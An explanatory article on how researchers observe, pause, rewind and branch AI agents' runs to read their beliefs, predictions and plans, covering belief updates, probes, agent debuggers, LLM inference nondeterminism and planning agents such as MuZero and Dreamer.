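# Observing an agent's beliefs, predictions and choices while it acts

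## What there is to observe in an acting agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations from an environment and chooses actions in it. Examples include a program playing a video game, a warehouse robot, and a language model that repairs software by issuing commands and reading the output. A log of such a system shows what it did. Researchers usually also want to know what the agent believes about its surroundings at a given step, what it expects to happen next, which action it prefers, and why. Engineers can use this information to find the step at which a failed run went wrong. People working on AI safety also want it because the explanation an agent gives for an action may not match what produced the action.

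### The loop

Four variables are enough to describe each step. The world is in some state s. The agent receives an observation o, which depends on s but may be incomplete or wrong. It combines o with its memory m, meaning whatever it has kept from earlier steps, and chooses an action a. The action changes the world and the next step begins. With t for the number of the step:

mₜ = update(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

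aₜ = policy(mₜ)

The standard formal version of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces it with the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots a turn, and its sensors sometimes misidentify a corridor as a corner. The paper splits the robot's controller into a state estimator, which estimates where the robot is, and a policy, which turns that estimate into a movement.

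The same split works for language model agents. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, call the two halves belief tracking and action selection, and their experiments show why it is useful to separate them. They kept an agent's sequence of questions fixed but had a hand-written rule or a stronger model update the beliefs instead. Asking informative questions then correlated much more strongly with high reward. The agent had been asking some useful questions but failing to make good use of the answers, which could not be seen from its score alone.

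### Updating a belief

When the world is only partly visible, the best an agent can hold is a set of probabilities over the states the world might be in. Call this b, so that b(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s. After it takes action a and receives observation o, probability theory fixes the new values:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a moves the world from s to s′, so the sum updates the old belief to account for the action. O(o | s′) is the chance of seeing o if the world is now in s′. The sign ∝ means the results still need to be scaled to add up to one.

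Suppose a key is equally likely to be in the left or right room, and a sensor indicates the correct room 80% of the time. The key doesn't move, so the sum over T changes nothing. If the sensor reads "left", the rule gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the left room and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the right room, which normalize to 0.80 and 0.20. A second "left" gives 0.80 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04, which raises the belief in the left room to about 0.94. If the second reading were "right" instead, that belief would return to 0.50.

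The transition function T matters once the agent moves. Kaelbling and colleagues use a row of four squares in which the third from the west is the goal and the other three look alike. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. An agent that starts with a probability of one third on each plain square, moves east and does not see the goal should then assign those squares 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, from west to east. After a second such move, it should assign 0.74 to the easternmost square, so it has learned a good deal about where it is even though it has seen only identical squares.

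Given a belief b computed in this way, the older observations add no information about the current state. This belief is also the right standard for judging the agent's, even when a researcher running a simulator knows the true state, because after one reading an agent that does everything correctly will still favour the wrong room one time in five. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) makes the same point about transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. It argues that a network that sees only part of a process cannot in general recover its exact state, so researchers should look for the ideal belief inside the network.

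The two rooms also help to separate the four questions from the start of this section. After one "left" reading, the agent believes the key is on the left with probability 0.80, but it should expect the sensor to read "left" again with probability 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.68. In general, for a fixed way of acting, the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the belief. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) applies this result to a transformer trained on poker games.

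The agent's preferred action also depends on the stakes. Suppose it gains 10 for entering the right room and loses 1 for each extra reading. If it loses 100 for entering the wrong room, then entering the left room at a belief of 0.80 has an expected value of −12, and the agent does better to take another reading. If it loses only 1 for the wrong room, entering has an expected value of 7.8, and another reading is no longer worth taking. An observer who sees the agent hesitate therefore cannot infer its belief without knowing its goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, write that an observer who knows any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often predict the third. They note that food and safety are reasonable guesses at an animal's desires. A language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, and many combinations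 of them fit the same behaviour.

Observing why an agent makes a choice is harder still. One agent may enter the left room because the sensor twice read "left", and another because the key was always on the left during training. To tell them apart, we have to change something, such as the readings, and see whether the choice changes too.

### What a trained network keeps in memory

An agent can behave as described above without storing the number 0.94. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with a problem much like the two rooms, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and listening gives the correct side 85% of the time. With their payoffs, the best policy for an agent that starts out undecided is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. The agent can follow this policy with a simple counter. In the key example, each surplus "left" reading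 multiplies the odds by four, so a counter at 2 carries the same information as a belief of 0.94. Somebody who knows the conversion can read the belief off the counter, even though the agent's memory contains no probability.

Neural networks make the search harder. A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the weights, the constants in that arithmetic, and they normally stay the same throughout a run. The activations are the intermediate numbers computed for a particular input. They are unlabeled and change at every step. If the network has inferred that the key is probably on the left, that conclusion is some pattern across hundreds or thousands of activations.

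Agents carry memory in two main ways. A game-playing agent often uses a recurrent network, which passes a list of activations, its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state corresponds to m in the loop. Computing the exact belief takes too much computation in practice, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so such agents learn a summary of the history instead. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the long-run reward of each action and compared their hidden states with the correct beliefs. As training went on, the hidden states came to carry more information about the beliefs that mattered for acting well and less about other beliefs. So if an observer cannot find a fact in an agent's hidden state, the agent may still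 have perceived it but had no use for it.

A language model agent works differently. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the mechanism. The model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Successive layers transform these lists and move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model then uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. In ReAct, a common agent design, the text begins with the task, and each action and observation is added to the end. This text serves as the agent's memory. At every step the model in effect reprocesses all of it to rebuild its estimate of the situation, though implementations save earlier calculations to avoid repeating them.

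A model's estimate can shift within a single text. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a model reading a series of numbers drawn from a distribution that changed partway through. The model's predicted average moved quickly to the new value, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. The shift appeared in both the model's output and its activations.

### Watching from outside and looking inside

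An observer without access to an agent's internals can record its inputs, its actions and its answers to questions. An observer with access can also read the model's activations and overwrite them. Researchers outside the company that developed a model can usually get this access only if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. Much of the work on activations therefore studies models smaller than the leading commercial ones.

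Herrmann and Levinstein argued in 2024 that a language model's internals are a better guide to its beliefs than its behaviour. An experimenter can find out what a person believes by offering bets, but it is unclear whether a language model would care about winning one. The experimenter can, however, read every number in the network and reset the model's memory at will. The case against relying on behaviour has weakened since, because language models now carry out long tasks and leave long records of their actions. Smith and colleagues recommend studying agents for this reason. When a model contradicts itself in conversation, researchers may have no way to tell which statement it believed, whereas they can observe a coding agent acting against what it said. Both behavioural and internal evidence improve when researchers can restore a saved moment of a run and continue it with one thing changed.

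### Present, decodable, reported, used

Whichever side the evidence comes from, "the agent knows where the key is" can mean four different things.

| Status of the fact | What it means | How an observer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The agent's input contains the fact or the evidence for it | Read the log and work out what follows |
| Decodable | The activations carry it in recoverable form | Train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the fact from activations, and test it on new runs |
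| Reported | The agent states it | Ask the agent, or read what it writes |
| Used | It makes a difference to the action | Change it and see whether the action changes |

None of these guarantees the next. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household. An agent that needs a knife receives an observation listing one on the table in front of it, but then reasons that it still has to find a knife and goes off to search. The researchers collected 100 cases of this sort and asked the agent a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact at three moments: before the action that led to the observation, after that action but before its result came back, and after the result. On average, the agents were undecided at first and formed a confident but wrong expectation once they had acted. The observation weakened that expectation only slightly,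 even though its text contained the fact.

An agent may not report facts that can be decoded from its activations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had language models play games with hidden information, then compared what probes recovered from the activations with what the models said when asked directly. The probes were more accurate for four of five hidden quantities, including an opponent's private card. The models' answers were more accurate for the fifth, a secret word, probably because the researchers had to use a cruder readout for it. The entries in the table therefore may not form a strict sequence, since an agent can report something that a particular probe misses.

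The models in the same study also often failed to choose the action that was best according to their own stated beliefs. Inside the network, a pattern that looks exactly like a belief may have no effect on the output. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model for activations arranged the way a belief over several possibilities should be. Only one of the candidates it found had support both from prediction and from an intervention on the activations. One standard intervention is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes to match. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compared ways of encoding a belief for a policy to use, and found that the encodings that preserved the belief best did not always lead to the best actions.

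### What the word "belief" claims

"Belief" in this field is an operational term for the agent's estimate of the state of its environment, and it implies nothing about consciousness. Some writers still think the term claims too much. *AI and World Models* (2026) states that there are no beliefs inside a language model, and attributes the contrary impression to the human habit of seeing a mind in anything that converses. A related objection is that a language model only predicts the next word and so cannot know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce.

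The operational reply is to set aside the system's inner nature and test whether attributing beliefs to it predicts anything. Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number, a degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, so this description fails for some systems.

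Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all these results and still refuse to use the word "belief". But *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviewed a range of philosophical theories of belief and found that almost all of them allow agents built on language models to have beliefs.

Researchers use "belief" in a stronger and a weaker sense, and the difference matters when reading beliefs from a running agent. Herrmann and Levinstein count an internal representation as belief-like only to the degree that it is accurate, coherent and uniform across topics, and that the model uses it to produce its output. Sobotka and colleagues mean the estimate that a simple probe recovers just before the agent acts, and they leave open whether the agent uses it.

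Two copies of one model, given the same facts, can also come to believe different things within a page of text. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A belief measured at one step of one run may therefore not hold for the next.

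## Pausing, rewinding and branching a run

An agent's belief can change from one step to the next, so an observer must be able to stop a run at a chosen step and, ideally, return to it later. Between two steps, the state of a run consists of the agent's memory, the state of the world, and the source of any randomness that either will use next. Programs usually take random numbers from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. If an observer saves all three parts of the state, the run can restart from that point and continue exactly as it did before. A network's weights need saving only once.

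Restoring only part of a run's saved state changes the run. Suppose the agent looking for the key has received two "left" readings. If the observer restores the world but not the agent's memory, the agent's belief returns from 0.94 to 0.50. If the observer restores both but not the random seed, the next reading may be "right" instead of "left", and the two runs differ from then on.

The simplest tool is single-stepping, which pauses the program after each step, but it only works forwards. To go back, the observer needs a record of the run, and there are two main ways to make one. Record-and-replay stores only what the program could not reproduce by itself, such as messages from outside. It returns to an earlier step by restarting the program and feeding those inputs in again at the right moments. The other way is to log every change to the agent's state and go back by undoing the changes.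 After returning to an earlier step, the observer can also change something there and start a branch.

### Agents programmed with explicit beliefs and goals

All of this is easiest to follow in agents whose beliefs, goals and plans are separate entries in a program's data. Active Components' *Introspector*, a chapter of the manual for the Jadex agent platform, describes a window with a panel for each that updates as the agent runs. An observer can change a belief by double-clicking it and typing a new value. They can also remove a belief, end a plan or change the state of a goal.

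A further panel lists the internal actions the agent is about to process and lets the observer run a chosen number of them. The agent handles an event in one go in "cycle" mode and in three steps in "step" mode. It first finds the plans that apply, then selects among them, and then schedules the selected ones, so the observer can see which plans the agent could have chosen as well as the one it chose. These controls cannot rewind the agent.

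Being unable to go back through a run is a serious limitation, because cognitive agents most often fail by not selecting the right action, and the cause usually lies far back in the run. *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs* (Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, 2017) aims to make going back practical by recording a run so completely that a programmer can visit any moment of it without running the program again. Existing omniscient debugging tools for ordinary programming languages slowed programs down by a factor of 2 to 300. The researchers expected recording to slow agent programs less, because a tool can log decisions and changes of belief instead of every low-level operation.

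They tested this on four agents that controlled characters in Unreal Tournament 3, a fast-moving shooting game. They ran the system ten times with each recording method and counted how many decision cycles the agents completed in a minute.

| What the system recorded | Cycles per minute, four agents together | Storage per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,256 | none |
| Incoming events only | 3,266 | 8 MB |
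| Events and changes of state | 2,974 | 16 MB |
| Events, changes of state and positions in the source code | 2,937 | 21 MB |
| The complete state each time | 316 | 1,560 MB |

Recording only events did not measurably slow the agents, but replaying a one-minute run from those events took about 2.5 seconds, and going back a single step meant replaying almost everything before it. Replay also required the agents to be deterministic, which they often weren't, since an agent might pick a random item from a list or try its rules in random order. Logging changes of state removed both problems and let the tool reverse a whole run in about half a second, but it slowed the agents by roughly 10%.

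The log has to contain the actual change, not just the action meant to cause it. If an agent adds a belief it already holds, nothing changes, so a tool that tried to undo the action by deleting the belief would reconstruct a state that never existed.

Storing complete snapshots cut the number of cycles by about 90%. The game did not slow down to match, so each agent went from about 14 decisions a second to little more than one. An observer using this method would have had a complete record, but not of how the agents play at their normal speed.

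Koeman and colleagues therefore checked whether their lower-overhead method also changed behaviour. They took 84 single-agent programs and 42 three-agent programs that students had written to control robots moving blocks, together with the students' own tests. They ran each program 100 times to find its failures, then counted how many runs it took to see all those failures again, with and without recording, for a total of almost 23,000 runs. Every failure reappeared with recording on, and no new ones appeared. The three-agent programs needed 11 runs on average and occasionally as many as 300, but recording made no significant difference to the number (p = 0.43). This is good evidence that recording doesn't change behaviour in the block world, which the researchers describe as rather static. They did not repeat the check in the shooting game, where a 10% loss of speed seems more likely to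 matter.

Unlike a neural network, an agent of this kind has decision rules that a developer can step through, so the developer can even use a run record to find the cause of a failure. In one example, a robot had the goal of holding a block and believed it was standing at the block, but never picked it up. The developer went to the moment when that belief and goal last changed, stepped through the program from there, and found that some decision rules were in the wrong order.

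### Rewinding a trained agent

For trained networks, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, describe a simulator that treats the agent as a black box and learns about it by changing its surroundings. They begin by rewriting the loop so that nothing in it is left to chance. The world, the observation, the agent's memory and the action would normally each involve some randomness. The researchers draw one random seed, ω, at the start and make everything else a fixed function of it:

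sₜ = W(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)

oₜ = O(sₜ, ω)

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)

aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

Given ω and a starting state, these equations determine the whole run, so the simulator can rewind to any earlier step and reproduce the steps that followed. Researchers can change ω at the start to get a fresh run, or keep ω and change the state at step 2 to get a branch that shares step 1 with the original. Any later difference between the branch and the original must come from that change, because everything else is the same.

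Their first test shows why this is useful. An agent starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze and has to collect a reward pill at the end of one of the two arms. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A was trained only in mazes where the floor type and the pill's location always went together, so that sand meant one arm and grass the other. Agent B was trained on all four combinations. The researchers then placed both agents in mazes of the kind that A knew, and in half the cases moved the pill before letting the agent go. In other runs they changed the floor. They estimated the following probabilities from 1,000 runs:

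| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left when the pill is on the left, nothing changed | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the pill is on the right, nothing changed | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Goes left when the researchers set the pill on the left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right when the researchers set the pill on the right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Goes where the floor pointed in training, when the researchers set the floor | 0.996 and 0.987 | 0.515 and 0.497 |

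The two agents are almost impossible to tell apart when the researchers change nothing. When the researchers set the pill's location themselves, agent A finds it only about half the time, while agent B still almost always finds it.

The value of one half follows from how the intervention works. When the researchers choose the pill's location independently of the floor, each floor type occurs half the time:

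P(left | pill set on left) = ½ P(left | floor 1, pill left) + ½ P(left | floor 2, pill left)

For an agent that attends only to the floor, one of the probabilities on the right side of the equation is 1 and the other is 0, which gives 0.5. In the unchanged mazes, a pill on the left always comes with the same floor, so the second term never appears and the agent looks perfect.

A second experiment tested whether an agent uses its internal memory. At the start of a wide corridor, the agent sees a patch of grass or sand that indicates which arm holds the reward. It can see only one square around itself, so the patch is out of sight by the time the agent has to turn. An agent with a recurrent network and an agent with no internal memory each went to the correct arm at least 97% of the time.

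The agent without memory managed this by walking along the left or right wall, depending on the patch, and then turning towards the arm on that side, so its position served as its memory. The researchers showed this by pausing the run after three steps, moving the agent to the opposite wall and letting it continue. The recurrent agent still reached the correct arm with probability 0.996. For the agent without memory, the probability fell to 0.107 for one type of patch and 0.004 for the other. An observer who had saved only the network's activations would not have found this information, because it was in the world state.

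Google DeepMind released code for these experiments as an "agent debugger". Each saved point, or node, contains the agent's internal state and seed, the state of the environment, the last action, and the last observation and reward. One function moves the run forward a step. Another runs until a user-defined condition is met, makes a change there, and continues. The user can alter the agent's seed or the environment's, move or remove objects, replace a floor tile, or dictate the agent's next several actions. After a change to the environment, the debugger also redraws the agent's view, since the agent would otherwise choose its next action from an outdated one. When the user dictates an action, the network still computes its own preferences and its estimate of future reward, and the debugger records them. An observer can therefore lead an agent somewhere it would not have gone and see what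 it would have done at each step. The released version supports only one family of two-dimensional grid worlds.

Other interfaces display a network's activity while the agent moves. In one, a small transformer has to look at a ball or a key at the start of a corridor, then go to the matching object at the far end. The user moves the agent with the keyboard, and the screen shows the probability the network gives to each action and the earlier steps it draws information from. The network also takes a target reward as an input. In one layout with a high target, its probabilities did not seem to favour either turn strongly. When the developer set the target to zero and changed nothing else, it turned towards the wrong object 88% of the time. The network must have had the information needed to tell the objects apart, even though its probabilities under the high target gave little sign of it.

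### What pausing means for a language model agent

A language model agent is in some ways easier to pause than a game-playing agent. The model computes nothing between calls, so saving the text so far preserves most of the agent's memory. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) treats this recorded sequence of observations, reasoning and tool calls as the counterpart of the execution trace programmers use to debug ordinary software.

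The observer can fork the text at any point. The natural places are just before the agent program calls the model and just before it carries out a tool call the model has requested, such as running a command or opening a web page. With enough access to the model, the observer can also cut its output at a particular token, keep or change that token, and let the model continue from there.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) is a debugger of this kind for coding agents. It stops before and after each call to the model or a tool, and lets the user edit the prompt or the tool call before continuing. It also shows how the agent has changed the code so far. Connecting it to three existing agents took about 40 changed lines each. In a study with twelve participants, those who used it found 60% of the planted or existing faults in the agents' own programs, against 17% for those who worked from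 raw logs. Scores on questions about what an agent had done were similar, at 67% with the debugger and 64% with raw logs. Stepping through a run seems to have helped people find faults in the program around the model much more than it helped them understand the model's behaviour.

Rewinding a run requires saved copies of its earlier states. For conversations between several agents, *DoVer* (2025) stores the messages and tool outputs up to each step, along with the model's name and settings. To test a suspected cause of failure, it loads a saved state, rewrites one message and lets the conversation continue. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which saves every agent's state before each new message. When a user edits an old message, AGDebugger opens a new session with the same history as the original up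 to the edit.

Restoring the text is not enough if the agent has been changing files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and the state of its environment at each saved point, and restores both together. The environment is a directory of files, so rewinding reverts edits, brings back deleted files and removes new ones. Restoring the files may still not be enough, because an agent's workspace also includes running programs with their own memory (*DeltaBox*, 2026). Several popular coding agents go back by resetting the files with Git, a version-control system, so the memory of any program that is still running no longer matches the files it was using.

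Copying a run exactly can be a mistake, because both the original and the copy could carry out the same pending action. A fork in *Agent libOS* (2026) therefore drops actions that were waiting to run and removes permissions that have expired or that allow only a limited number of uses.

After restoring a point, the observer can sample many continuations from it. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so a single continuation shows only one of the things the agent might have done. Suppose an agent would run the tests first in 60% of continuations from a given point. Two unedited continuations from that point will differ in whether the agent runs the tests first 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. So if the observer edits a message, reruns once and sees a different action, the edit may have had no effect. To find out, the observer has to compare how often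 the agent takes the action across many edited and many unedited continuations.

In the AGDebugger study, Epperson and colleagues gave eight people a failed run by a team of five agents and half an hour to steer it to the right answer. One task was to find the number of at bats for the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977. The agents tended to return the figure for a famous player instead. All eight participants edited messages, 24 times in total, most often to make an instruction more specific, but only two got the exact answer. Participants were often unsure whether an edit had done anything. One resorted to capital letters to tell the agents not to summarize a whole page. The two who succeeded had both edited messages near the start. The researchers suggest that a late change in a long conversation may have little effect because the model still responds to the earlier messages.

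### Where the rerun stops being the same run

An observer may be unable to reproduce a run because some environments can't be reset. A web page, for example, may depend on programs running in the browser and on a remote server, neither of which the observer can fully save. AGDebugger uses a "good enough" saved point, consisting of the page's address and the position on it, and relies on the agent to look at the page again before continuing. Rewinding also can't unsend an email. Zhuang and colleagues can't undo network requests or calls to outside services either, but they avoid repeating them by restoring earlier tool results from the log instead of running the tools again.

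If an agent can't be reset, Déletang and colleagues suggest using data from similar agents to predict what it would have done in another branch. In their example, an unknown agent takes a red pill in one room, and they ask what it would have done if the other room had been open. Using data from two agents, one trained to prefer red pills and the other green, they estimated a 0.992 probability that it would have taken the red pill there too. The estimate assumes the unknown agent is one of those two kinds, and nobody can check the answer by experiment.

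The model's own computation may not repeat either, even if the temperature (how randomly the software picks tokens) is set to zero so that it always picks the most probable one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs at this setting changed with the type and number of processors and with the number of requests handled together. The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the last digit. In a common format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast software, the order depends on how many requests are being processed at once. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the last digit can decide which one is picked, and every later token then follows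 from a different text.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) showed that a processor gives identical results when it repeats the same multiplication on the same data a thousand times. A model's answers vary because the number of other users' requests arriving at the same moment can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. In the lab's experiment, one prompt sent 1,000 times produced 80 different answers. After the lab rewrote the relevant operations to always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) brought this method to SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

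The fix makes models slower, and people who use a model through a company's servers can't apply it themselves. Some partial remedies slow the model less. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes one that reduces disagreements between runs at different numerical precision and adds less than 4% delay, but it doesn't guarantee identical outputs. It is safer to store the tokens the model produced in the run record. An observer can then restore everything before the fork exactly, and only the continuation is uncertain. With an open-weight model, they can also feed the stored text back through the network to recover its activations at any earlier step, apart from small rounding differences.

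Observing a run can also change it. Recording snapshots made the shooting-game agents miss most of their decisions, and a language model agent held at a breakpoint for ten minutes may resume on a web page that has logged it out. Pausing the agent and its environment together avoids this. The agent must also stop because some game-playing networks choose better moves if they get extra computation while the game is paused.

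Asking an agent questions disturbs it more directly. An observer can copy a recurrent network's hidden state without altering it, but a question put to a language model agent becomes part of its memory. If somebody asks the household agent from the previous section whether there is a knife on the table, the question may lead it to look at the table. The usual solution is to save the run, ask the question on a branch, and then discard the branch. This protects the original run, but the answer still comes from an agent whose attention has just been drawn to the knife. AgentRewind has a similar effect by design, because it inserts a note about what went wrong into the restored context. The note helps the agent recover, but a researcher could not tell whether a different outcome came from the note or from chance without also rerunning from the same point with no note.

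### Why an exact replay does not explain a choice

Even if none of these problems arose and the observer could replay a run perfectly, down to every number in the network, agents A and B in the T-maze would still look the same. Each replay would show an agent crossing the same floor to the same pill, so repeated replays would add nothing. The two agents differ in what they would do if the pill were somewhere else, which the recording doesn't show.

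Déletang and colleagues give an even simpler example. A red agent and a blue agent stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same time. The leader picks a direction at random, and the follower copies it, except that 10% of the time the follower also picks at random. If we only watch, the probability that blue is the leader stays at 0.50, whatever the agents do. The researchers then force red to step left. If red were the leader, blue would almost certainly go left, so when blue goes right, the probability that blue leads rises to 0.82. When blue goes left, it falls only to 0.36, because blue might have picked left anyway.

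Branching tests only the changes that somebody thinks of making. Déletang and colleagues note that finding the feature an agent relies on can be much harder than discovering that it relies on the wrong one. An observer who had only moved the pill would have learned that its location had little effect on agent A, but would not have known to try changing the floor.

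## Agents built so that their beliefs and plans can be read

An observer has less to guess if the agent stores its expectations in a readable form. The programmed agents in the previous section do this, because a developer wrote each belief and goal as a separate entry. Some agents that learn by trial and error nearly do the same. They learn a world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond to an action, and use it to simulate sequences of steps called rollouts. An observer can save the rollouts to see what the agent expected, although the predictions may be wrong and the agent may not act on them.

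### One decision of a MuZero-style agent

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plays these board games at a superhuman level although nobody gave it the rules. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead using a simulator that applied the real rules. MuZero looks ahead in a model it has learned, using three networks:

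- The representation network turns recent observations into a hidden state.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and estimates its value, meaning the reward still to come. It also gives each action a probability, called the policy prior.

Suppose MuZero is playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. It first encodes the current board as a hidden state, which becomes the root of a search tree. It then runs a fixed number of simulations. Each one starts at the root and follows the highest-scoring move at every position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The score is roughly:

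score(a) = Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations that tried move a, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the prior probability of the move, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The second term steers the search towards moves with a high prior and few simulations.

Say the search has tried "up" 16 times with an average result of 0.50, and "left" 9 times with an average of 0.55. The priors are 0.6 and 0.4. "Up" scores 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 5/17 = 0.72 and "left" scores 0.55 + 1.25 × 0.4 × 5/10 = 0.80, so the next simulation tries "left". At the new position, the networks compute a hidden state and a value, and MuZero updates the averages along the path. If the result is 0.45, the average for "left" falls to 0.54 and its count rises to 10.

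After its last simulation, MuZero samples a move with probabilities that depend on the visit counts at the root. In the simplest setting, a move with 70 of 100 visits has a 70% chance of being chosen. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

In the finished tree, the visit counts show how strongly the agent prefers each move, and the most visited path is the nearest thing it has to a plan. The averages show what it expected from the alternatives. A low count can mean that the search found the move to be bad or that the prior kept the search from exploring it, so an observer should read the prior as well.

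### Decoding a Dreamer-style agent's predictions

Dreamer is a family of agents that also learn a world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, report that its third generation was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out how the model works. With x for the image the agent sees and a for its action, the main steps are:

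hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

Here h is the agent's running memory, ẑ is a compact guess about the current situation before the image arrives, and z is the corrected version afterwards. The sign ~ means that the agent samples from a probability distribution. The agent's prediction (ẑ) is kept separate from its updated belief (z), and a decoder network can combine either one with h to produce a picture. To see further ahead, the observer repeats the process with ẑ in place of z.

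*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) does this for Minecraft. The model received five frames of video and the list of actions that followed, then predicted the next 45 steps without more images. Because the researchers supplied the actions, the predicted images show what the agent expected the world to do. To see what the agent expects to do, an observer has to let the agent's policy choose the actions during the rollout.

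Unlike MuZero, Dreamer imagines future runs during training rather than when it acts. Its policy learns from these runs and then picks actions directly from the current h and z. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes the agent as learning from predicted states "without having to generate images". So when an observer uses the agent's model to produce a decoded future, the agent may never have computed that future before acting.

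### How much a readable plan helps

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much an agent's internals help an observer predict what it will do. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban, each for 25 million steps. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly. MuZero uses a hand-designed search, while Thinker learns for itself how to use a world model. The DRC agent is a recurrent network with no separate world model, but it plays better when given extra computation, which suggests some form of planning. IMPALA is a standard agent that shows no sign of planning.

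The researchers then recorded up to 50,000 steps from each trained agent and used them to train a separate network, the predictor. Its input was the current board and the action the agent had just chosen, and its output was the agent's next five actions. A prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. In a second task, the researchers painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. They tested the predictors on 10,000 further steps, with and without access to the agent's internals.

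| Agent | What the predictor could read | Next five actions | Visit to the blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The most visited rollout | Rose from 40% to 87% | Clear gain |
| Thinker | All rollouts and a summary of the search tree | Similar gain | Clear gain |
| DRC | The hidden state at each internal step | Moderate gain | No gain |
| IMPALA | The last layer that processes the image | Moderate gain | No gain |

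If errors were independent across actions, predicting all five actions correctly 40% of the time would correspond to about 83% accuracy on each action, and 87% would correspond to about 97%. Access to the plan would then have cut the error rate per action from about 17% to about 3%.

The moderate gains for DRC and IMPALA are harder to interpret, because their activations may contain plans or may just describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from than the raw image. IMPALA gained too, so such a gain is not by itself evidence of a plan. Chung and colleagues left the question open, and other researchers have since looked for plans directly inside the DRC.

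The blue square shows another advantage of a separate world model. The square never affected reward, so DRC and IMPALA gained nothing by representing it. It appeared in the explicit planners' rollouts because Chung and colleagues had trained those planners' models to predict the whole board. This training also made their MuZero easier to read than the original, which isn't trained to predict the board.

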